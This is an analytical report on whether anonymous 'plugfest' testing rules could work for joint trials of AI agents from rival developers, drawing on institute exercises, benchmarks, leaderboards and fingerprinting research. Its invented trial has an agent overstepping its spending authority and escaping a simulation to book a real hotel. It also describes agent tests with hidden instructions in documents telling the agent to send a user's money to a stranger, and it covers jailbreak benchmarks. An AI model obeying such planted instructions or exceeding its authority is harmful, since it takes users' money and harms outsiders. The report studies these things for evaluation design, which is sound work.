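The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. The institutes didn't name the six models, which *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls Models A to F. Singapore's institute led tests on fraud and leaks of private information, with Models A and B as the agents and Models C and D as judges. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) led tests of the hacking ability of Models E and F.

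In one kind of task, the user asks the agent to post messages from a file, and one of the messages contains a password. The agent passes if it leaves the password out or asks the user what to do. In another kind, a document the agent has to read contains a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The tools were simulated, so no money could move. Each agent worked alone, with no other company's agent involved, and the stranger existed only as a line of text.

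UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the results, reports that the agents passed only about 40% of the tasks in English. Model A's best pass rate in any language was about 57%, and Model B's was about 35%. The institutes say that they wanted to study test methods and that the results were not the primary focus, which probably explains why they identified the models by letter instead of by name.

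The scoring was also a good reason not to name the models. The two judge models disagreed with human reviewers on about 23% and 28% of the tasks. At a plugfest, engineers from every company in a session have to agree on the verdict. Here, naming the models would have exposed companies to criticism over verdicts they had no chance to contest.

#### Clues to the models' identities

The report contains details that could help a reader identify the models. Model B is a smaller model that anyone can download, and its developer officially supports English, French and Hindi out of the nine languages tested. A reader can check developers' documentation for a model that fits this description. The report also gives two numerical settings that limit which words Model F can choose from. Developers often recommend particular values for their own models, so these settings also narrow the search.

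Evaluators can't easily avoid this problem, because other researchers need the settings to interpret or repeat a test, and a fuller description of them fits fewer models.

Labelling models by letter also makes mistakes harder to notice. UK AISI writes in its summary that Model F became less accurate at higher "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random, while Model E was largely unaffected. Seah and colleagues found that Model E got worse and Model F was less sensitive. UK AISI seems to have swapped the letters. If the summary had named the models, the developer of the wrongly criticised one would have had a reason to ask for a correction.

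#### Who ran the tests and saw the outputs

The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In the fraud tests, Singapore's institute ran the agents and the other institutes reviewed the outputs in their own languages. Kenya's institute wrote ten new fraud tasks, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran a model in any exercise. They found no such record for Canada's institute either, so the division of work doesn't simply follow national wealth. The documents don't show whether the two institutes chose not to run models.

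The judge models were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's reviewers could recognise errors in Kiswahili, but Singapore had set the scoring method. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant lead part of the testing, have direct access to the models, and be free to publish separately. In a joint trial, a developer without its own copy of the logs would similarly depend on the host to find out why its agent failed.

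The listed contributors to the second and third exercises came from the institutes, not from the developers, so the anonymity doesn't look like a promise made to persuade companies to attend. Anyone could also download most of the models, so their developers couldn't have stopped the tests by refusing to take part.

#### Newer advice on what to disclose

The network now gives advice that is hard to reconcile with leaving out the models' names. Under its new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, it presented its first guidance for evaluators at a meeting in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Canada's institute wrote one of the accompanying articles, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which recommends that evaluators specify the model, its version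 and its settings, and disclose any conflicts of interest.

ISED does allow evaluators to withhold some information, such as instructions for making weapons, methods of attack, and test questions that future models could learn in training, but it doesn't list a developer's reputation as a reason for withholding. The article also distinguishes among the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers, who may need a detailed account of their own model's weaknesses. The Ethernet Alliance makes a similar distinction by giving each vendor a private report and everyone else an anonymous one.

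The network plans to work on guidance for testing agents next.

### MLCommons names systems once a test is mature

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops standard tests for AI, decides whether to name systems based mainly on how reliable the test is. It withheld the names in its first safety test, gave them in the finished version, and withheld them again when it introduced a new test.

*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) covers 13 models from 11 providers. MLCommons rated five of them high risk but didn't say which, explaining that the release was not meant to draw attention to any single model and that the test had numerous limitations.

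One limitation was that the automatic scoring was inaccurate. An AI model checked about 560,000 responses and flagged about 27,000 as unsafe, but when people reviewed 660 of the flagged responses, they agreed that only 358 (54%) were unsafe. A model's overall grade was the lowest of its grades in seven categories, so scoring errors in one category could determine it. Naming the five models rated high-risk might therefore have damaged a company whose model was fairly safe.

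*AILuminate* (2025) presents the finished version, and MLCommons published the results by name. MLCommons chose Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI because of the public interest in them, but it let companies that had sponsored the work decide whether to be included, so a sponsor that expected a poor grade could stay out.

In October 2025, MLCommons released a draft of a second test, on "jailbreaks", which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) states that the consortium's policy for tests still in development is to analyse only models that anyone can download and to report the results anonymously. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* lists the models as "De-Identified System 1" to "De-Identified System 39". Under attack, 35 of the 39 received a lower grade than before,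 and six of those fell by two grades.

Anonymity is much stronger among 39 systems than between two, but it doesn't hide everything. No system received a grade above "Good" for resisting jailbreaks, so anyone who learns that a particular model was tested knows it scored no higher than "Good", even without knowing which number it was assigned.

The automatic scorer for the jailbreak test had a false-safe rate of 17.1% and a false-unsafe rate of 29.7%. MLCommons says these error rates make the test unsuitable for high-stakes decisions, and it lists the anonymous results as another limitation of the draft. It planned to publish a finished version with named results in the first quarter of 2026, but in June 2026 it still described the test as a draft with anonymous results. When organizers promise to name systems once a test is ready, the results can therefore stay anonymous for longer than planned.

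Plugfest organisers usually say they keep results anonymous because the products are unfinished. MLCommons tested models that were already public, and withheld their names because the test itself was unfinished. Withholding names on these grounds protects readers from unreliable rankings and developers from unfair ones, but this reason no longer applies once the test is accurate enough.

### Evaluators that name systems without asking

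Other evaluators name AI systems without the developers' cooperation. *IBIB* (2026), a study by employees of Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses, ranks eleven named commercial systems, several of them from Iterate.ai's competitors. Some scored below 50. The vendors had no warning and no chance to reply before publication.

The study discloses this and the company's commercial interest, and includes none of Iterate.ai's own products. Readers can allow for the conflict of interest, but a vendor with a good explanation for a low score could give it only after the ranking was public. Before publishing, the researchers looked for terms that forbid such comparisons, similar to the DeWitt clauses in database licences. They found no explicit ban except from one company, which they call "Provider P".

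Independent organisations also publish rankings. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) announces one by FAR.AI, a research organisation, which ranks the safeguards of four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A developer that insists on anonymity in a joint trial may therefore see the same model ranked elsewhere, although that ranking wouldn't show how the model deals with another company's agent.

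### Private tests and public scores on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where users put a question to two unnamed AI models and vote for the better answer. It turns the votes into a public ranking. If one model scores *d* points more than another, the expected chance that a voter prefers it is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A lead of 100 points therefore corresponds to winning about 64% of the votes.

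*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a small group of developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the study period. In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the highest score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered several private versions of their own on Chatbot Arena and found that a developer could gain an advantage even when the versions were identical or nearly identical.

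Identical models can get different scores because each score depends on a limited number of votes. Suppose a developer enters several copies of the same model, and each score has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the best score will exceed the model's true score by the following amounts.

| Copies tested | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
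| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 20 | 19 points |

Ten copies of the same model would produce a 100-point gain from luck alone only if their scores had a standard deviation of about 65 points. A gain that large would more plausibly come mostly from real differences between versions. Choosing the best of ten different models is ordinary product development that benefits users, whereas choosing the luckiest of ten measurements benefits only the developer. An operator can separate real improvement from lucky selection by discarding the private votes and scoring the chosen version again with new ones.

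Ion Stoica, a co-founder of LM Arena, which operates the ranking, told TechCrunch that the study contained inaccuracies and questionable analysis. LM Arena said in a statement that a developer isn't treated unfairly just because another chooses to submit more tests. That would be a reasonable answer if every developer knew about the option and could use it equally, but the study describes an undisclosed policy for preferred companies.

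Repeated tests and uncounted trial runs also raise ETSI's success rates, which makes the technology as a whole look better. Selective reporting on Chatbot Arena instead raises one named developer above another. A report that lists only successes can also favor some vendors over others if readers can't see how many attempts each vendor made.

### Who decided what to publish

| Test | Who ran it | Named in the results | Who chose what to publish |
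|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Each company, on the other's models | All models | Each company, after exchanging results |
| Institutes, first exercise, 2024 | Lead institutes | The only model | The institutes |
| Institutes, second exercise, 2025 | Singapore, with extra runs by Australia and Japan | Both models, but not which result was whose | The institutes |
| Institutes, third exercise, 2025 | Mainly Singapore, the UK, Australia and the EU | None | The institutes |
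| MLCommons, first draft, 2024 | MLCommons | None | MLCommons |
| *AILuminate*, finished version | MLCommons | All systems | MLCommons, but sponsors could stay out |
| MLCommons, jailbreak draft, 2025 | MLCommons | None | MLCommons |
| *IBIB*, 2026 | Iterate.ai's employees | Eleven systems | Iterate.ai's employees |
| Chatbot Arena | The site, using visitors' votes | Models in the public ranking | Preferred developers could choose among private scores |

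These cases provide little evidence that anonymity persuades AI developers to take part. In most of the anonymous tests, the evaluator used models that anyone could download and didn't need the developers to take part. OpenAI and Anthropic had a choice, and they agreed to a test that named them both. But they are only two companies, and they tested finished models, so a developer with an unreleased agent could still refuse a test that would name it.

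### The OpenID Foundation's event for agent software

The events most like a plugfest for agents test the protocols that agents use. One such protocol, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), connects an AI agent to tools and data, such as a company's calendar or customer records. The OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, has organised an MCP interoperability event for a conference in Las Vegas that opens on 7 December 2026.

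The tests concern identity and permission. An agent's software, called the client, identifies itself with a web address. An authorisation server decides whether to trust the client and, if it does, gives it a digital pass. The client presents this pass to the server that holds the data. Some tests involve three companies because an agent from one organisation needs access to another's server without making the user log in again.

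Participation is free and open to all. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Gartner IAM Summit Dec 2026 MCP Security Interoperability Event*, companies had to commit by 10 August and complete at least one successful test with a partner by 16 October. They could keep testing until the conference. Under the rules, once a company commits, its name and logo will appear in the official results. Read literally, this includes a company that never passes a test.

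Each company fills in a table about its partner's product. It ticks a feature that worked, writes "unable to test" if one of the products doesn't support it, and leaves the cell blank if both should support it but the test failed. In the Foundation's invented example, a client called SuperIDE can prove its identity to a server called MegaIDP with a shared secret, but not with a signed digital token. MegaIDP's maker therefore ticks the first method and leaves the second blank.

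The Foundation accepts the tables only if they don't contradict each other. If one company ticks a feature and its partner leaves it blank, neither table counts until they resolve the difference. The OpenID Foundation tells participants to agree on each result before submitting it. As with ETSI's approval rule, a company could keep a failure out of the record by refusing to agree.

The published summary makes participants look much better than the individual tables do. A product gets a tick for a feature if any partner ticked it, so MegaIDP still gets the tick if it fails with SuperIDE but passes with another client. The summary should also show how many partners each company tested successfully with, which would reveal a product that worked with only one. A blank cell in the summary is as ambiguous as a missing entry in IHE's database.

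The OpenID Foundation plans to publish all the accepted tables after the event. The tables name both companies and distinguish a failure from "unable to test", so readers will be able to look up which pairs of products failed. ETSI keeps that information in confidential session reports.

Companies have nearly four months between the commitment date and the conference to repair a fault and retest, so they are less likely to have a failure left to publish. An NDA, by contrast, makes an existing failure less likely to become public. Successful participants can also apply to demonstrate their products to potential buyers at the conference, which gives them a reason to accept the publicity.

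### Conformance tests for MCP and A2A

The MCP project also provides conformance tests for clients and servers. A developer can run them on its own computers without a partner, and no competitor has to see the result.

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced in 2025, links agents to each other instead of to tools. Each agent publishes a description of what it can do, which other agents use to send it requests. The A2A project's compatibility kit checks whether an agent's description and messages follow the specification. Testing with this kit comes closer to a joint trial, because A2A could carry the conversation between a buying agent and a selling agent. But the kit takes the place of the other agent, so it doesn't test how two real agents would behave towards each other.

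The same limit applies to the OpenID event, even though its participants test with real partners. A successful test shows that the right agent reached the right server with valid permission. A shopping agent could pass this test and still pay twice the market price or tell the seller how much its user is willing to spend.

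## Whether plugfest rules would work for AI agents

The case for holding joint trials of AI agents under plugfest rules rests on four premises:

1. Developers stay out of joint trials because they fear that a failure will become public under their names.
2. Plugfest rules can hide who failed.
3. A trial of agents yields results that an organiser can report in the same way as a plugfest's.
4. The public doesn't need the information that stays hidden.

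Each of the four is only partly true. If all were fully true, rival developers could test their agents together without risking their reputations, and nobody else would lose much.

### Obstacles other than reputation

Fear of bad publicity probably does deter some developers. Under the decision rule for plugfest vendors, a ban on naming matters most to a company that expects to fail and has a lot to lose, such as one with an unfinished agent. But OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to tests that named them both, and the joint tests so far include no example of a developer refusing because of naming. Even with a ban, a developer that joins a trial risks showing rivals a model before its launch, giving them text to train on, and creating evidence for a lawsuit.

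Rivals pay close attention to new models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the Chinese developer MiniMax collected answers from Claude through fraudulent accounts. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. A trial with an unreleased agent would show competitors what it can do before customers see it, and their engineers would remember what they saw even under an NDA. Developers could avoid this by bringing only agents already on sale, but then they couldn't use the trial to fix faults before customers encountered them.

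MiniMax wanted the answers for "distillation", which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions. In NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), three American security agencies accuse six Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission. China's commerce ministry denied this and replied that the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*

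A joint trial would produce far less text than these campaigns, in which Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges between Claude and three companies. In a trial with four developers and 100 runs for each pair, each developer's agent would take part in 300 runs. At 20 exchanges per run, that is 6,000 exchanges, or about one for every 2,700 in the campaigns.

But a small set of recordings can still be useful for training. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained weaker models on recordings of stronger agents solving computer problems. About 1,100 successful recordings raised one model's score on a standard test from roughly 3.5% to 13.8%, and 15,300 raised it to 24.3%. Failed attempts also helped. The model scored 16.1% after training on 2,500 failures by a DeepSeek agent, slightly more than after training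 on 8,100 successes by Claude Opus 4.6. *LIMI* (2025) reports that 78 carefully designed demonstrations worked better than 10,000 ordinary samples.

So 300 transcripts can be enough to matter. But the largest gains went to models that started far behind, and a leading developer would probably learn less from a rival's conversations about hotel rooms. If the rival's agent is already on sale, anyone can collect more transcripts by paying for access. Distillation is therefore a serious objection to bringing an agent only if the agent is unreleased.

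The host can reduce the risk by giving each developer the full log of its own agent but only the messages the other agent sent. This withholds the other agent's private reasoning, which distillers particularly want. DeepSeek, for example, asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers step by step.

The contract should also forbid training on the transcripts but allow repairs, and it would have to define the difference. TechRepublic's *Claude API Controversy* quotes Anthropic's terms of service, which forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model without express approval. If a selling agent built on Claude exposes a fault in a rival's buying agent and the rival fixes it, the rival has arguably used Claude to improve a competing product.

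Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025 over an alleged breach of these terms. But it said it would keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. The two companies published the results of their joint exercise later that month, so a commercial dispute does not have to end testing with a narrow purpose.

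The American agencies advise developers to defend against distillation by subtly altering their models' answers to suspected distillers. If a selling agent did this to a rival's buying agent during a trial, the results would no longer show how the two behave with customers, so all participants would have to switch this defence off.

Liability is harder to remove by contract. *TRACE* (2026), a study of how to mark agents' logs, calls attribution the first step of liability when an agent causes harm. A joint trial creates logs that a court could use to attribute harm, even if the public report names no one. OPNFV's rules disclaim the organiser's and test laboratory's liability to participants and third parties. Participants can accept such a clause, but third parties, such as a hotel that receives a hundred false bookings, have not agreed to it. A developer that sells an agent after seeing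 it fail in a trial will also struggle to deny knowing about the fault.

### Recognising a model by its text

Only a few companies develop leading AI models, so a joint trial would be small, and anonymity protects participants less at small events. If the organiser also publishes examples of what the agents wrote, the text may reveal the developer.

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 responses from each model, using 10,000 to train a classifier and 1,000 to test it. The classifier identified the correct model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

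Word choice explains much of this accuracy. GPT-4o often used "certainly" and "such as", while Claude often used "according to" and "based on". When the researchers shuffled the words in each response, a classifier still identified the model 88.9% of the time.

A host may not be able to hide these habits by rewriting the text. Sun and colleagues had another model paraphrase the responses, and a new classifier trained on the paraphrases was right 91.4% of the time. Translating the responses into Chinese was hardly more effective at hiding the habits. Summarizing them reduced the accuracy to 58.1%, still almost three times the rate for guessing.

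Newer research suggests that thorough rewriting makes models harder to identify, but not enough to keep them anonymous. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) tested models from eight families with a simpler classifier and only 799 prompts. The classifier's accuracy fell from 81% on the original text to 72% after a full paraphrase, and to 56% when they also removed the formatting, capital letters, punctuation, and opening and closing words.

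An agent would be easier to identify from several excerpts than from one. If a report contained five paraphrased excerpts from the same agent, and the classifier had an independent 72% chance of naming the right developer for each, it would be right about at least three of them 86% of the time.

The developer of an unreleased model can also be identified, even though nobody outside the company has samples of the model's writing. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained their classifier on the oldest of four model versions from each of five developers. It correctly identified the developer of the later versions 84% of the time, and 74% when the subject matter changed as well.

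### Recognising an agent by its actions

Publishing only a list of actions, with all the text removed, may not hide which agent produced it. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared ten coding agents by the order in which they searched, read, edited and tested files. That order alone was enough to identify the agent 85.7% of the time. For example, in one agent built on Claude 4, 60% of the transitions between actions were from reading one file to reading another. Some of the agents ran in different software, which also affects the order of actions, so the models weren't the only source of the differences.

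Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, kept that software the same and compared 24 current models on coding tasks designed to bring out differences, such as one in which a test contradicted the written instructions. They identified between 91% and 99% of the models correctly, depending on the software. When they added models missing from their reference library, balanced accuracy, which averages success on known and unknown models, was about 80%. A reader of a published log couldn't choose the tasks and would probably do worse.

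However, if the host tries to hide the partners' identities from each other, a participant could choose what its own agent sends to help identify a partner. In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) told several older models to pose as GPT-4o, and a classifier based on writing style then identified only 30% of the models. Asking the agents to copy strange strings, such as an identifier with an invisible character in it, and watching how they recovered from the resulting errors identified 96%. A developer in a joint trial could have its agent send a similar string as a booking reference.

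| What the reader has | Candidates | Correct | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text (Sun and colleagues) | 5 | 97% | 20% |
| Paraphrased text (Sun and colleagues) | 5 | 91% | 20% |
| Paraphrased text (Modarres and colleagues) | 8 | 72% | 12.5% |
| Paraphrased text without formatting or punctuation (Modarres and colleagues) | 8 | 56% | 12.5% |
| Text by newer versions of known models (Ko and colleagues) | 5 | 84% | 20% |
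| Order of actions (Oderinwale) | 10 | 86% | 11% |
| Actions on specially designed tasks (Wang and colleagues) | 24 | 91–99% | 4% |

Some evidence suggests that a host could disguise the text. In *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) rewrote one model's summaries to resemble another's, and classifiers attributed them to the imitated model 61% of the time. In a trial with four developers, though, this would make readers suspect an innocent participant. The published messages would also no longer be what the agents had written. It would be better to publish only counts and describe the typical failures in the host's own words.

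### Two agents that wait for each other

Result counts mean less for agents than for most plugfest products, because each agent in an open-ended interaction decides what to do next. When a car unit calls an emergency centre, by contrast, the standard specifies what each side should send, and the engineers can check whether it arrived.

Suppose a traveller's agent and a hotel's agent are arranging a room. The hotel's agent offers one for €140 and holds it for ten minutes. The traveller's agent accepts the price, but its developer has trained it not to pay until it receives a booking number. The hotel's agent issues booking numbers only after payment. Each waits for the other, the ten minutes pass, and the traveller has no room.

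The exchange failed because each agent took the sensible precaution of waiting for the other to go first. Neither sent an invalid message or misunderstood the other, and each would have succeeded with a partner that was willing to go first. On a second attempt, the hotel's agent might send a booking number early, and the same two agents would succeed.

An organiser therefore needs many runs of each scenario. If a pair's true success rate is 90%, its result in 100 runs will usually fall between 84% and 96%, so a difference of five points between two pairs could easily be chance. Rare dangers are even harder to measure, because a pair that does something dangerous in 3% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without doing so.

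The results also become outdated quickly, because developers often replace the model behind an agent. The host has to report which versions it tested, at least to the participants, and make sure that nobody changes a model during the week. Publishing the versions would identify the developers, so readers of an anonymous total can't tell whether it still applies to the agents on sale.

No standard defines most of the possible failures. ETSI says an event needs a publicly available standard, or a draft of one, before planning can start. Protocols such as MCP and A2A set out how agents exchange messages, but not whether the buyer or seller should commit first. They also can't define whether an agent fails if it pays €150 for a quiet room when a noisy one costs €140, because that depends on what the traveller wanted. The host would have to write the pass criteria, and all the developers would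 have to accept them before the first run.

Wherever possible, the criteria should rely on records, such as the simulated hotel's bookings and the amount paid out of the simulated bank account. An AI judge would add its own errors, as the judge models did in the government institutes' exercise on agents.

Records show what happened but not which agent caused it. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers can't yet consistently compare methods for tracing an agent's behaviour to its causes. The host could repeat a failed scenario with its own reference agent in place of each participant in turn. If the booking succeeds in both cases, the problem probably lies in the combination of the two agents. The host should also keep its own record of the messages, since *TRACE* warns that companies may delete or rewrite steps before they pass a log on.

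An organiser can publish totals as at a plugfest, but should describe them as results for particular scenarios and combinations of agents. Reports of defects in a standard would transfer almost unchanged. ETSI publishes these without naming the vendors that found the defects, and the organiser of an agent trial could similarly recommend a common rule that the seller issues a provisional booking number before payment.

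### Who needs the names

Whether the public needs the hidden information depends on how people would use it. Someone writing a booking protocol needs to know how often agents stall and why. But a traveller choosing between four assistants needs to know which one overspends, and can't tell that from an average for all four.

Naming a faulty agent is of little use if it is a prototype that the developer repairs before selling it. If the agent is already on sale, its name is probably the most useful fact in the report. The traveller may have no other way to learn which agent is faulty. Customers notice dropped calls, but they may never find out that an agent paid €30 too much for a room.

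### A trial with four developers

The following design applies plugfest rules to four imaginary developers, A, B, C and D. Each brings one unreleased agent that can act for either a traveller or a hotel. A neutral host with no agent of its own runs the trial, using a simulated hotel and bank that are cut off from the internet.

1. Before the trial, the developers sign an NDA and agree on 50 scenarios, the pass criteria, and a list of findings that the NDA doesn't cover.
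2. Each of the six pairs completes every scenario twice, swapping roles, which makes 100 runs per pair and 600 in all.
3. Only the two developers in a pair see its results. Each receives its own agent's full log and the messages from the other.
4. At the end of the week, the host gives all four developers the overall total.
5. The developers have 60 days to make repairs, and the host then repeats the trial with 50 new scenarios.
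6. After 90 days, the host publishes the totals for both rounds and the list of participants, but no transcripts.

The host sorts the runs into four groups. A run is a success if the booking goes through and both agents record the same terms. It is a stall if the agents make no booking although one was possible. It is a mismatch if they record different terms. It is an overstep if an agent exceeds its authority, for example by paying more than its user allowed, whatever else happens in the run.

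These results for the first round are invented.

| Pair | Succeeded | Stalled | Mismatch | Overstep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 94 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| A and C | 91 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| A and D | 79 | 14 | 4 | 3 |
| B and C | 93 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| B and D | 82 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| C and D | 71 | 20 | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 510 (85%) | 57 | 21 | 12 |

The public sees only the bottom row, which shows that stalling is the most common problem and that an agent exceeded its authority in 2% of runs. It doesn't show that D's agent took part in 68 of the 90 failures.

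A knows of 36 failures in its own 300 runs, 21 of them with D. It can subtract those 36 from the total to learn that the other three pairs had 54 failures between them, but not how many each pair had. It will suspect D, because D was its worst partner and belongs to two of those three pairs.

D learns the most. It saw 68 of the 90 failures, so the three pairs without it had only 22 in 300 runs. D can tell from this, without seeing any other pair's results, that its agent is much weaker than the others, and it has 60 days to improve it before the second round.

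Suppose one of the twelve oversteps was more serious, and D's agent found a way out of the simulation and sent a booking to a real hotel. The NDA makes an exception for harm to outsiders, so the host stops the trial and tells the hotel the same day. The host also gives a regulator D's name, the agent's version and the logs. The reporting laws might not require this for a single false booking, so the developers have to agree to it beforehand.

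| Reader | Learns from the first round | Doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 85% success, the kinds of failure, that one agent reached a real hotel, who took part | Which developer's agent failed |
| A | Its own results with each partner, the total | How the other 54 failures divide among three pairs |
| D | Its own results, and that pairs without it failed in only 7% of runs | Which of its rivals did best |
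| Regulator | The total, and full details of the escape with D's name | The names behind the other 89 failures, unless it has the power to demand them |

The rules would also have to stop developers from announcing their own success rates. A succeeded in 264 of its 300 runs (88%), B in 269 (90%) and C in 255 (85%). If all three published these numbers, any reader could calculate D's. Each run involves two developers, so their four success counts add up to 1,020, twice the 510 successful runs. That leaves 232 for D, or 77%. At an event with 22 vendors, a few such announcements would do little harm.

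Anonymity in this trial therefore depends on all four developers keeping quiet, and on nobody else testing the agents once they go on sale. The developers' lawyers would also have to check that exchanging results complies with competition law.

### Naming everyone by consent

Alternatively, all four developers could agree before the first run that the host will publish the whole table with their names. Each could check the draft for errors and add a reply, but couldn't withdraw its results. OpenAI and Anthropic also exchanged findings before they named each other's models.

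The case for naming developers is strong when there are so few. Anonymity offers D limited protection, because its three partners all saw its agent fail and outsiders have only four names to choose from. Meanwhile, the public loses a lot. With the full table, a hotel could see that agents from A, B and C succeeded with each other in 93% of runs, and that it should be careful with D. The host could publish transcripts without worrying that readers might identify the developers, so outsiders could check its verdicts. A and B would get credit for their work, and customers would press D to fix its agent.

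But D might not come, because it knows its agent is unfinished and it has no obligation to take part. The host would then test three pairs and report 278 successes in 300 runs. That is 93%, which looks better than the 85% with D included, but the trial would have left out the agent that most needed testing. Nobody would discover D's 68 failures, including the escape to a real hotel, until customers used the agent. The best argument for plugfest rules is that they could bring D in, and the anonymity only has to be good enough to do that.

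Publishing company names can also mislead readers. C and D stalled in 20 of their 100 runs together, and a reader would probably blame D because it did badly with everyone. But C's agent may be unusually cautious and have caused some of those stalls, since C stalled more often than B with both A and D. Publishing a ranking of the four companies would give these differences too much weight before anyone has shown that the scenarios and pass criteria are sound. MLCommons withheld names from its first safety test for a similar reason.

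On balance, plugfest rules suit a first trial of unreleased agents, while naming by consent suits agents that people can already buy. Developers could combine the two by agreeing in advance that the host will publish only totals for prototypes, but will retest any version that goes on sale and publish its results by name. D could then bring its unfinished agent and repair it in private. It would still risk some damage to its reputation, but mainly from faults it left in the product it sold. If D withdrew before the retest, the host should announce it, because otherwise a developer could use the private round to find its agent's faults and then avoid the public one.
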